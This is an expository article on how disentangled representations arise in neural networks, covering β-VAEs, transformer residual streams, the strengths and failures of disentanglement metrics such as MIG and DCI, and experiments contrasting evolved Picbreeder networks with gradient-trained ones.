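# Explaining how disentangled representations arise inside neural networks

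## Disentangled representations and what a causal explanation of them must contain

A neural network turns each input into a series of representations, lists of numbers that record how active its units are at successive layers. Researchers call a representation disentangled when it keeps separate properties of the input, such as an object's size and its position, in separate parts of the list. Some networks learn disentangled representations even though their training data has no labels for these properties. Research on why this happens began mostly with image models and now also covers transformers and recurrent networks.

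Image compression gives a simple case. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shape varies in size, angle and position. The network's middle layer has only ten numbers, and the second half of the network has to redraw the picture from them. Together the ten must hold shape, size, angle and position, but nothing in the task fixes which number holds which property. When Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained a network of this design, one number came to track horizontal position, another vertical position, another size, and a pair of them angle. They did not name a number that held shape alone, and they rated the separation good though imperfect. When they trained the same design on the same pictures with one setting of the training objective at 1 instead of 4, all but one of the numbers mixed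 at least two of the properties.

The properties in this example are factors of variation, and the ten numbers are latents, the coordinates of an internal code. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, suggested that factors are things one could change without changing the others. This works for the size and position of a flat shape but not for the three rotations of a solid object, because the result of two quarter turns about different axes depends on their order. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, conclude that no code can represent the three rotations separately, and that they belong together in one part of it.

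Bengio found early examples of disentanglement encouraging. In a network trained on unlabelled Amazon reviews, some units responded to the type of product and others to whether the reviewer liked it. But he wrote that the field had no clear understanding of why some algorithms move towards disentangled representations and others do not. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues showed that researchers could raise or lower the degree of disentanglement with one setting. They hypothesized that disentanglement results from a tight limit on how much information the latents can carry, together with pressure on them to be statistically independent.

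### Three grades of separation

People use "disentangled" to mean different things. The 2018 paper by Higgins and colleagues lists some of the disagreements, such as whether a factor should take up one dimension or several and whether the code has to line up with particular axes. Distinguishing three grades of separation makes much of this easier to handle, and two factors are enough to illustrate them.

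Let s be the size of a shape and p its horizontal position, each varying independently between −1 and 1. Suppose a layer has two neurons.

A representation is linearly decodable when each factor can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant. The code (s + p, p), where s is size and p is position, is linearly decodable because subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives the size, and the second neuron's activity is the position. But a change in size moves the activity in the direction (1, 0) and a change in position moves it in the direction (1, 1), only 45 degrees away.

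In a factored representation, each factor has its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region within the space of possible activities), and these subspaces are at right angles to each other. The code (s + p, s − p) is factored because changing size, s, moves the activity along (1, 1) and changing position, p, moves it along (1, −1), even though each neuron responds to both factors.

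The strictest grade of disentanglement is an axis-aligned representation, in which each neuron or latent encodes at most one factor, as in the code (s, p).

| Activity of the two neurons | Linearly decodable | Factored | Axis-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + s)·cos(πp/2), (2 + s)·sin(πp/2) | no | no | no |
| s + p, p | yes | no | no |
| s + p, s − p | yes | yes | no |
| s, p | yes | yes | yes |

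The code in the top row is entangled in all three grades, but it keeps all the information about size and position. Distance from the origin gives the size and the angle gives the position, and no weighted sum of the coordinates can compute either.

The grades nest only if we first specify the coordinates in which to read each factor. In the 2017 network, the two latents that held the angle seemed to encode its cosine and sine. Neither latent carried anything else, so the code was axis-aligned for that factor, but a weighted sum of the latents can recover only the cosine and sine, not the angle in degrees.

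Published definitions fall at different points on this scale. Bengio's working definition was that a simple transformation of the code, such as a linear one, predicts the factors, ideally from only a few of its elements. The basic requirement is the lowest grade, and the ideal is closer to the strictest. The β-VAE paper defined disentanglement by single latents, which means axis alignment. The 2018 definition requires independent subspaces that each change with only one factor, and it allows any rotation of the axes. Read literally, it also admits (s + p, p), because it does not require right angles. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, look for a matrix A and a constant vector b such that x = AZ + b, where x lists the factors and Z is the network's activity. If A exists, the factors are linearly decodable. If its rows are also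 close to orthogonal, they call the representation disentangled.

The difference matters because the grades can have different causes, so explaining the weaker grade does not by itself explain the stronger one. Vafidis and colleagues prove a theorem about networks that solve many classification tasks at once. It guarantees linear decodability, for common output functions, once there are at least as many suitably varied tasks as factors, but it guarantees orthogonality only when the tasks far outnumber the factors.

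### Variational autoencoders

The network in the opening case is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. It has an encoder and a decoder, both ordinary neural networks, with noise in between. For an image x the encoder outputs two numbers for each latent j: a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ. The latent itself is a random draw,

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ·εⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder receives the whole list z and outputs a reconstructed image, Dec(z). Training adjusts the weights of encoder and decoder to lower a loss, averaged over all images, which Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, write in this form:

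L = ‖Dec(z) − x‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between output and input summed over the pixels. The sum over the latents in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's probability distribution for z is from a fixed distribution called the prior. In the prior, each latent independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The network is the original VAE when β = 1 and a beta-VAE when β has another value, usually above 1.

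A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the picture. Making the latent more precise raises the penalty. If the encoder places it at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, and β = 4 raises this to about 9.2. Training therefore favours precision where it lowers the reconstruction error most. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues found that intermediate values of β separated the factors best. When β was too low, the latents stayed entangled. When it was too high, they could no longer carry all the factors and were again entangled. Good separation often came with blurry reconstructions.

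The main thing to explain about VAEs is why beta-VAEs keep producing axis-aligned codes, since none of this obviously favours the axes. Rotating all the latents together leaves the prior unchanged. Zietlow and colleagues point out that the same is true of the VAE objective in its general form, so a code like (s + p, s − p), suitably scaled, should do as well as (s, p).

Two sets of artificial images are the usual test material. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 black-and-white pictures like those in the opening case, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 angles and 32 by 32 positions. Colour is a sixth factor but is always white. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 colour pictures of a solid object in a room, one for every combination of floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing orientation. Because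 every combination occurs exactly once, the factors in both sets are statistically independent. Factors in photographs rarely are, and the independence in these sets may be part of the reason the separation appears.

### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on sequences of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence to which every layer adds its output. A typical layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much to draw on every position available to it, and adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons, then works on each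 position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁),  hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l and h′ₗ is its value halfway through the layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have written up to that point. A researcher can therefore split it into contributions and trace each one to a component. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with about 64, so heads can write to different subspaces without interfering with each other.

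The residual stream has no natural set of axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Axis alignment therefore means little there, and the strictest grade of disentanglement worth claiming is a factored representation. Inside an MLP, however, single neurons are meaningful units because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

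Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give a clear case of the middle grade. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side and merged the five outputs at each step into one token out of 432, so that nothing in a token shows that it has parts. To predict the next token, a model must track the likely state of each process. It could do this with a joint code, which reserves dimensions for combinations of states and here needs 242 of them, or with a factored code, which gives each process a separate subspace and needs 10. In a model trained on independent processes, about ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in activity, which points to the factored code. Decodability alone would not have distinguished the two codes, because a weighted sum can also recover each process from the joint code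 by adding up the entries for all combinations that contain a given state.

### Two questions under one "why"

Asking why a network separates size from position can mean asking which parts of the trained network do it, such as which encoder units respond to size and which connections keep their output away from the position latents. It can also mean asking why training produced those parts when others would have reconstructed the images equally well. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish the computations a model performs from the reasons those computations developed. They judge that most work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, deals only with the computations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's priorities similarly, but also points to a growing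 body of work on how mechanisms form.

The two questions need different experiments. Suppose someone finds three units in the encoder that compute size and feed only one latent, and shows that disabling them garbles only the size. That would establish how this network handles size, but not whether the units arose because of β, the independence of the factors in the data, or the way size changes the pixels. The comparison between β = 4 and β = 1 shows that a training setting makes a difference, but not where in the network the separation happens.

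### What a complete explanation supplies

A causal explanation that covers both questions has four parts.

1. It states the claim exactly: which grade of separation, for which factors, at which layer.
2. It identifies the components that do the separating, and backs this with interventions on the network such as activation patching, which replaces part of the activity on one input by the activity on another. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may find one working route and miss others that do the same job.
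3. It names the feature of training responsible, whether in the data, the objective, the architecture or the optimiser. Forecasting the outcome is not enough for this. As Biderman and colleagues note, one can fit a curve to past training runs and predict a property without understanding what drives it.
4. It reports an experiment in which taking that feature away takes the separation away, while a matched control, a change of similar size that leaves the feature in place, does not.

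By this standard, the 2017 β-VAE comparison is a beginning. Its claim is clear enough, that position, size and angle are axis-aligned at the latent layer, but the components are missing. It also only partly isolates the cause, because lowering β from 4 to 1 changes both how much information the latents can carry and how strongly training pushes them towards independence.

Zietlow and colleagues came much closer to a causal explanation. They argued that in the standard datasets, the directions in which pictures vary most on a small scale happen to line up with the factors, and that a VAE aligns its latents with those directions. To test this, they trained a network to add a faint pattern to every picture, designed to make an entangled code easier to decode than a disentangled one, without changing the factors behind the picture. Then they trained beta-VAEs from ten random starting points on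 each version of the data and measured axis alignment with the mutual information gap, a score that is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does.

On 3DShapes the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.09, whereas with random noise of the same maximum strength, used as a control, it was 0.66. A separation method that does not use the VAE objective scored 0.44 on the original pictures and 0.47 on the altered ones, so the factors could still be found in the altered pictures. The dSprites result is weaker. The designed pattern lowered the beta-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but plain noise alone lowered it to 0.14, which Zietlow and colleagues attribute to noise drowning out factors that change few pixels, such as the angle. Their scores also concern only the strictest grade, so a network whose score fell to 0.09 may well have kept its factors linearly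 decodable.

Several training runs per condition are necessary here. The 0.60 for unaltered 3DShapes is an average with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a single lucky or unlucky run could have hidden the effect or created a false one.

The length of training also matters, because if training stops early, an intervention that only delays a representation can look like one that removes it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example from language models. It studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Deleting the training samples that a tracing method had identified as important for these heads suppressed or delayed their appearance, while deleting random samples, as a matched control, had a negligible effect. But the models trained on the reduced data eventually reached comparable induction scores.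 The chosen samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed, while their eventual formation depended on the training data as a whole.

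## What disentanglement scores measure and what they leave out

Researchers developed several scores for disentanglement, including the mutual information gap that Zietlow and colleagues used to measure axis alignment, because judging it by eye was unreliable. They usually judge it by eye with a latent traversal. A researcher encodes one picture, varies a single latent in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and decodes a picture at each step. If the shape grows from one picture to the next and nothing else changes, the latent appears to control size alone.

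Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, consider traversals useful for noticing that a model has failed, but not for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need rows for many pictures, random seeds and stages of training, and the judgement would still be subjective. A single row can also mislead. In the code (s + p, p) for size and position, changing the first latent while the second stays fixed changes only the size, so the row looks disentangled even though the first latent's value also depends on position. The mixing is visible only in the row for the second latent, where size and position change together.

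### How the main scores work

To compute a score, researchers take several thousand pictures with known factors and record the latents for each, usually the means μ without the added noise. Each score summarises the relation between factors and latents differently.

Kim and Mnih's own score carries the name of FactorVAE, the VAE variant they introduced with it. It works as follows:

1. Fix one factor, say size, at a random value and draw a batch of pictures in which everything else varies.
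2. Encode the batch and divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole data set.
3. Note which latent varies least within the batch.
4. After many batches, assign each latent to the factor it most often went with. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment names the right factor.

Kim and Mnih wanted to replace the score from the β-VAE paper, which trains a linear classifier to identify which factor was held fixed from the differences between pairs of codes. They found a β-VAE that scored 100 per cent, with shape left out of the test, even though its latents ignored the angle. The classifier could identify the angle by elimination, because if both position coordinates and the size varied, the fixed factor had to be the angle.

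The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no classifier. The entropy H(w) of a factor measures the uncertainty about it, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The mutual information I(w; z) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the value of the latent z is known. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, defined the score for K factors as

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(wₖ; z₍₁₎) − I(wₖ; z₍₂₎)] / H(wₖ),

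where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor wₖ. For continuous latents, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, sorted each latent's values into 20 bins and estimated the information from 10,000 pictures.

DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They train one model per factor to predict it from all the latents, and extract from each model a number Rᵢⱼ, the importance of latent i for factor j. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the latent's disentanglement is

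Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. With two factors, a latent whose importance is split 80 to 20 scores only 0.28. The overall score averages these values, weighting each latent by its total importance, so unused latents hardly affect it. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the latents, and informativeness is the prediction error.

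The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score resembles MIG but uses predictability instead of mutual information. For each factor, it measures how well each latent predicts the factor on its own, then subtracts the second-best score from the best.

### Four codes for two coin flips

Let w₁ and w₂ be independent factors, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each carries one bit. If the latents are z₁ = w₁ and z₂ = w₂, each factor's full bit is in one latent and none of it is in the other, so MIG is 1.

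Now let z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ − w₂. A quarter of the time z₁ is 0, so both factors must be 0, and a quarter of the time it is 2, so both must be 1. The other half of the time z₁ is 1, and w₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So z₁ holds half a bit of information about w₁. By the same reasoning, z₂ also holds half a bit about w₁, and each holds half a bit about w₂. Both gaps are therefore 0, and so is MIG. But w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2, so both factors can be decoded perfectly, and they move the code in directions at right angles to each other.

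Copying a factor also reduces its gap to 0, even when no latent mixes factors. In the code (w₁, w₁, w₂), for example, two latents each hold the full bit about w₁. The gaps can also be 1 when a latent does mix factors. If z₁ = 2w₁ + w₂ and z₂ is constant, z₁ takes a different value for each of the four combinations and so determines both factors, while z₂ carries no information about either. Both gaps are then 1, although no weighted sum of the latents recovers either factor.

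| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | Strictest grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | axis-aligned |
| w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | factored |
| w₁, w₁, w₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | axis-aligned |
| 2w₁ + w₂, constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

The DCI values rely on the prediction model dividing importance evenly between equally useful latents, which not all models do. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, found that a lasso, a linear model that favours few inputs, uses only one of several copies, so a duplicated code wrongly gets a perfect completeness score. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did not have this problem. The choice of model also affects scores for trained networks. Eastwood and Williams's beta-VAE, trained on pictures of a teapot, got a disentanglement score of 0.66 with the lasso and 0.90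 with the forest.

As Locatello and colleagues explain, MIG and SAP test whether each factor is encoded in one latent, whereas DCI disentanglement tests whether each latent encodes one factor. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code that stored each of four angles as its cosine and sine, as the 2017 β-VAE network seemed to do with its one angle. The code scored 0.0 on MIG and 1.0 on DCI disentanglement with a random forest.

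Researchers disagree about whether the rotated code in the second row should get zeros. Chen and colleagues chose the MIG partly to penalise such codes, which they regard as entangled. Carbonneau and colleagues reply that rotation leaves the factors as independent as before, and that a good metric should find the right angle from which to view them. Both positions make sense once we specify which grade of disentanglement is being claimed, since the zeros are correct for axis alignment but wrong for a factored representation. In a transformer's residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary, a low MIG would therefore not count against disentanglement.

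### What a score cannot distinguish

All of these scores depend only on the joint distribution of factors and latents, meaning how often each latent value occurs with each factor value. They do not measure how the encoder computes the latents.

Suppose one encoder computes size (s) and position (p) in separate groups of hidden units, each feeding one latent. A second encoder first computes s + p and s − p in its hidden layer, then adds and subtracts them to get the same two latents. Both encoders get identical scores, and with the same decoder they produce identical traversals. But disabling one hidden unit would damage only one factor in the first encoder and both in the second. Refining the scores cannot remove this limit, because their input does not include the hidden layers, where the encoders differ. Comparing networks by their outputs has the same problem, since different networks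 can agree on every output.

A score also depends on the list of factors the researcher supplies. If size (s) and position (p) are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent. For a researcher who lists the sum and difference as the factors, the representation (s + p, s − p) has a MIG of 1 and (s, p) has a MIG of 0. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this point, which limits what any method can learn from unlabelled data.

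Even in a physical system, it can be unclear which quantities to count as factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage from current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that recovers only temperature and current has therefore lost no information. In a similar case with ten factors, where two factors jointly determined a third, a code that omitted the third scored lower on DCI disentanglement even though it had lost no information.

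The need for labels also limits the use of these scores in practice. Locatello and colleagues got stable results with 10,000 labelled examples and much less stable ones with 100. Photographs rarely come with complete labels for lighting, pose and everything else that varies.

### How far the scores agree

Early comparisons gave reason to doubt these scores. *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels, 2019) trained six VAE variants on simple rendered images and computed five scores for each. The variant with the lowest combined score had promising traversals and left the fewest latents unused, though none of the six looked truly disentangled. The study was small, with limited tuning, and its conclusion relied on the same kind of visual inspection that the scores were meant to replace.

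Locatello and colleagues had much more data, from more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. Most of the scores rose and fell together on dSprites, but they agreed only mildly on several other data sets. Two models trained on 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled in traversals, but MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked them in opposite orders. The first model had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the second had 0.33 and 0.94.

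The choice of score also affects tuning. Locatello and colleagues selected a training setting by its score and compared it with one chosen at random, using a different random seed. The selected setting did at least as well in 81.9 per cent of trials when they judged it by the same score on the same data, but in only 62.1 per cent when they judged it by another score. Carbonneau and colleagues later ranked 36 configurations of a beta-VAE by many scores and found that the rankings were often weakly or even negatively correlated.

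Carbonneau and colleagues constructed codes by formula, so that they knew the right answer and could tell which scores were wrong. They recommended DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice. They found that DCI with a lasso scored pure noise above 0.3, and that the β-VAE paper's score stayed perfect even when every latent was an equal mixture of two factors.

In 2026, Joshi and colleagues extended this approach to conditions closer to current practice, such as correlated factors and codes with many more dimensions than factors. They concentrated on DCI disentanglement, R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). R² is the share of each factor's variance that a model, often a linear one, can predict from the code. MCC pairs each factor with one latent and averages the strength of the correlations. Of the 62 papers they reviewed from two neighbouring fields, 25 relied on MCC,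 more than on any other measure.

None of the measures examined met all four requirements, and MIG failed three and met the fourth only partly. MCC was 0.83 for a code of pure random numbers when there were half as many latents as samples. It also approached 1 for linearly mixed codes when the factors were strongly correlated. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for a linearly mixed code as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. R² was the most robust to correlation and noise, but a linear R² tests only linear decodability, the weakest grade.

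These results come from constructed codes, so accidents of training can't explain the wrong scores, but the results don't show how often trained networks produce such cases. The risk is greatest for language models, where a layer has thousands of dimensions and researchers may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise also reporting the score of a random code of the same size.

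The older scores are still in use. *GDLAM* (2026) applies MIG and DCI to codes for robot actions, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE score and DCI.

### Generalisation to new combinations

Researchers also look for evidence of disentanglement by withholding some combinations of factor values during training and checking the network's performance on them afterwards. For example, the training pictures might show hearts everywhere but squares only on the left. If the network handles shape and position separately, it should also perform well on pictures of squares on the right.

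Montero and colleagues showed in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) that more disentanglement does not necessarily lead to better generalisation to new combinations of factors, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025). Their work covered only unsupervised models and models that give each object its own part of the code. Schott and colleagues then found that many of the usual design choices in supervised learning were not enough either. In later studies, networks with suitable representations still failed because they memorised examples or relied on shortcuts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models failed when the factors interacted, and calls the relationship between disentanglement and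 generalisation unclear.

A model can score highly and still fail on new combinations. A score computed from pictures of familiar combinations does not show how the encoder will handle a new one, such as a square on the right. Even if the encoder gives that square the correct latents, the decoder has not been trained to draw from them. Good generalisation also cannot establish axis alignment, because a linear model that works on (s, p) can work equally well on (s + p, s − p).

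Disentanglement did not reliably help classifiers learn from few examples either. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latents, and divided their accuracy after 100 labelled examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not consistently have higher ratios, although there was some sign of this on 3D Shapes. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that disentanglement might help more on tasks that depend more directly on how the latents are structured.

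### Using scores in a causal explanation

Scores are useful for stating the effect an explanation must account for and for detecting when an intervention has changed it. For axis alignment, MIG and DCI disentanglement cover more together than either does alone, because MIG is sensitive to factors split across several latents and DCI disentanglement is sensitive to latents that mix several factors. For linear decodability, a linear R² is enough. None of these scores tests whether a representation is factored. That test requires measuring the angles between the directions that carry the factors, as Vafidis and colleagues did.

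Such a change in score has to be distinguishable from the variation between training runs, which was large in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. On average, the training method and its strength setting together explained 59 per cent of the variance in scores, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

When a score falls, researchers also need to find out why. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that MIG and SAP both go to zero as the latents lose information about the input, whether or not any factors mix. An intervention that raises β too far can therefore produce the same low MIG as one that rotates the code. The R² of a linear regression that predicts the factors from the latents helps separate the two cases. If MIG falls while R² stays high, the latents still encode the factors, but mix them or store copies of them in several latents.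 If both fall, the latents have either lost information about the factors or now encode them nonlinearly, and a more flexible predictor, such as the random forest in DCI, can show which.

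## Networks with the same outputs and different internal representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but represent it differently internally. Visitors to a website bred one over many generations, and the researchers trained the other by gradient descent.

### Two networks that draw one skull

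Each network maps the position of a pixel to its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, the distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every pixel. A researcher can also draw the activity of any hidden neuron as a map over the pixels. Nobody could do this for every possible input to a language model, because there are far too many.

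The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections to networks that started small. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set a target. The neurons used a mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves. A neuron that computes a bell curve of x has the same activity on the left and right of the picture, and so does any later neuron that depends only on it.

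The evolved network had connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture of a skull at 256 by 256 pixels, and its skull looks identical to the original.

The two networks' activation maps differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. All but 24 of its maps simply copy a map from an earlier layer. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows the two halves of the face as symmetric. Its maps are a patchwork, and many have fine stripes and speckles that look nothing like a skull.

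Kumar and colleagues also swept single weights through a range of values and redrew the picture at each one. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the whole face and nearly always break its symmetry. Two other Picbreeder images showed the same contrast. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, but in the trained network, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. They chose the printed sweeps to show each network at its best, and published the full set.

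Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents a single regularity, here the likeness of the two sides of the face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation. "Factored" has a looser meaning here than in the middle grade of separation, since they did not measure whether the eyes and the mouth occupy subspaces at right angles. Fracture is also separate from the three grades. A network could be axis-aligned, with a copy of size in each of two neurons that carry nothing else, and still be fractured if it computes the two copies separately and uses them in different situations.

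### The choice of axes

A layer's neurons are only one set of axes for describing its activity, so the trained network might be orderly along other directions, as the code (s + p, s − p) is. Kumar and colleagues considered this unlikely given how disordered the maps were, but ran two checks.

They first applied principal component analysis to each layer. This replaces the neurons with new axes, ordered by how much of the variation in activity each explains. Maps drawn along the new axes looked slightly more organised, but still far less organised than those of the evolved network.

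Principal components are only one of infinitely many possible sets of axes, so the other check did not rely on a particular set. The researchers shifted a random column of weights in a random layer along a random direction, which is equivalent to rotating the axes at random and then sweeping a single weight. The evolved picture still changed in recognisable ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one still lost its structure.

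The contrast between the two networks therefore does not depend on looking at individual neurons. But checking random directions cannot rule out hidden order in the trained network, because a random direction will almost never match the few directions in which that order might appear. Finding those directions would take a targeted search.

### What output tests can show

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations, and much of their evidence is behavioural. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. This suggests that it did not use the same procedure to add every kind of object.

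GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned a single procedure, or several that all work, just as the trained skull network seems to draw each side of the face separately and gets both right. Inconsistent outputs can thus be evidence of fracture, but their absence is not evidence against it. Gradient descent also does not always lead to fracture. For example, the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept independent processes in separate subspaces.

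### What might have caused the difference

The skull comparison shows that the representations differ, but not why, because the two networks' histories differ in almost every respect. The evolved network started small and its weights changed by mutation, while the trained network had its full size from the start and its weights were updated using gradients. People selected the evolved network's ancestors without aiming for a skull. Symmetry appeared among these ancestors between steps 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth also came before the skull, so the skull could develop from both.

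Kumar and colleagues think this history matters most, and they cite an experiment that narrows the possible explanations. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human selection. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at fractured representations. If so, evolution and gradual growth are not enough to produce disentangled ones. But the experiment removed both human selection and the open-ended history, so it cannot separate their effects, and a network's size is only indirect evidence of how it represents an image.

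The evolved wiring is another candidate. When Kumar and colleagues kept the original sparse connections, randomised the weights and trained by gradient descent, all three runs got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull. Do, Shah and colleagues had more success with the layered version in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026). They preserved the weights of exactly 0 or 1, which encode the wiring, and retrained the rest. Many hidden maps became symmetric, but the effect was partial and depended on the training settings. No one selected pictures during this retraining, so the wiring seems to retain some of the benefit of the evolutionary history that produced it.

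Do and colleagues also looked for helpful wiring without copying it from an evolved network. They trained a dense network, found pairs of neurons in the same layer with very similar maps, deleted one of each pair at random, retrained, and repeated. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparsity alone cannot explain it. When they varied only the number of layers, their score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell with more or fewer layers.

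These experiments vary fewer things at a time than the original comparison. Their score is the share of non-zero weights that the researchers can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture, for example as a skull. This is a weak measure of separation, because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts towards the score just as much as one that only moves the jaw.

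### Rewarding compressible activity

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce more regular representations by changing the training objective. They train a second network, an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer, to reconstruct the activity of the main network. They call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The main network then minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_aux,

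where L_task is its ordinary loss, L_aux is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The main network can lower L_aux by making its activity easier to compress. It cannot do so just by making the activity smaller, because the researchers first rescale the activity to a fixed mean and variance.

The autoencoder could also lower the error by adapting to irregular activity, which would defeat the purpose. Sheppard and colleagues therefore update it only on the activity it already reconstructs best. They tested one version of the method that compresses a single neuron's activity across all inputs, which in the picture networks is its map, and another that compresses a whole layer's activity on one input.

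They applied both versions to the Picbreeder butterfly. Gradient descent without the penalty again produced irregular maps, while successful runs with it had many more symmetric maps and neurons that picked out prominent parts of the butterfly. Results varied with the random seed, and the penalised networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, so the outputs were not quite the same.

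Maps can be more regular without being better separated. The version that compressed single neurons produced many near-duplicates, and redundancy is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture. The comparison also relied on looking at the maps. Sheppard and colleagues mention an undergraduate thesis by Xu, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026), that instead applies total variation to activations, measuring how much a picture changes from pixel to pixel. This can detect speckle but not whether a smooth map mixes two factors.

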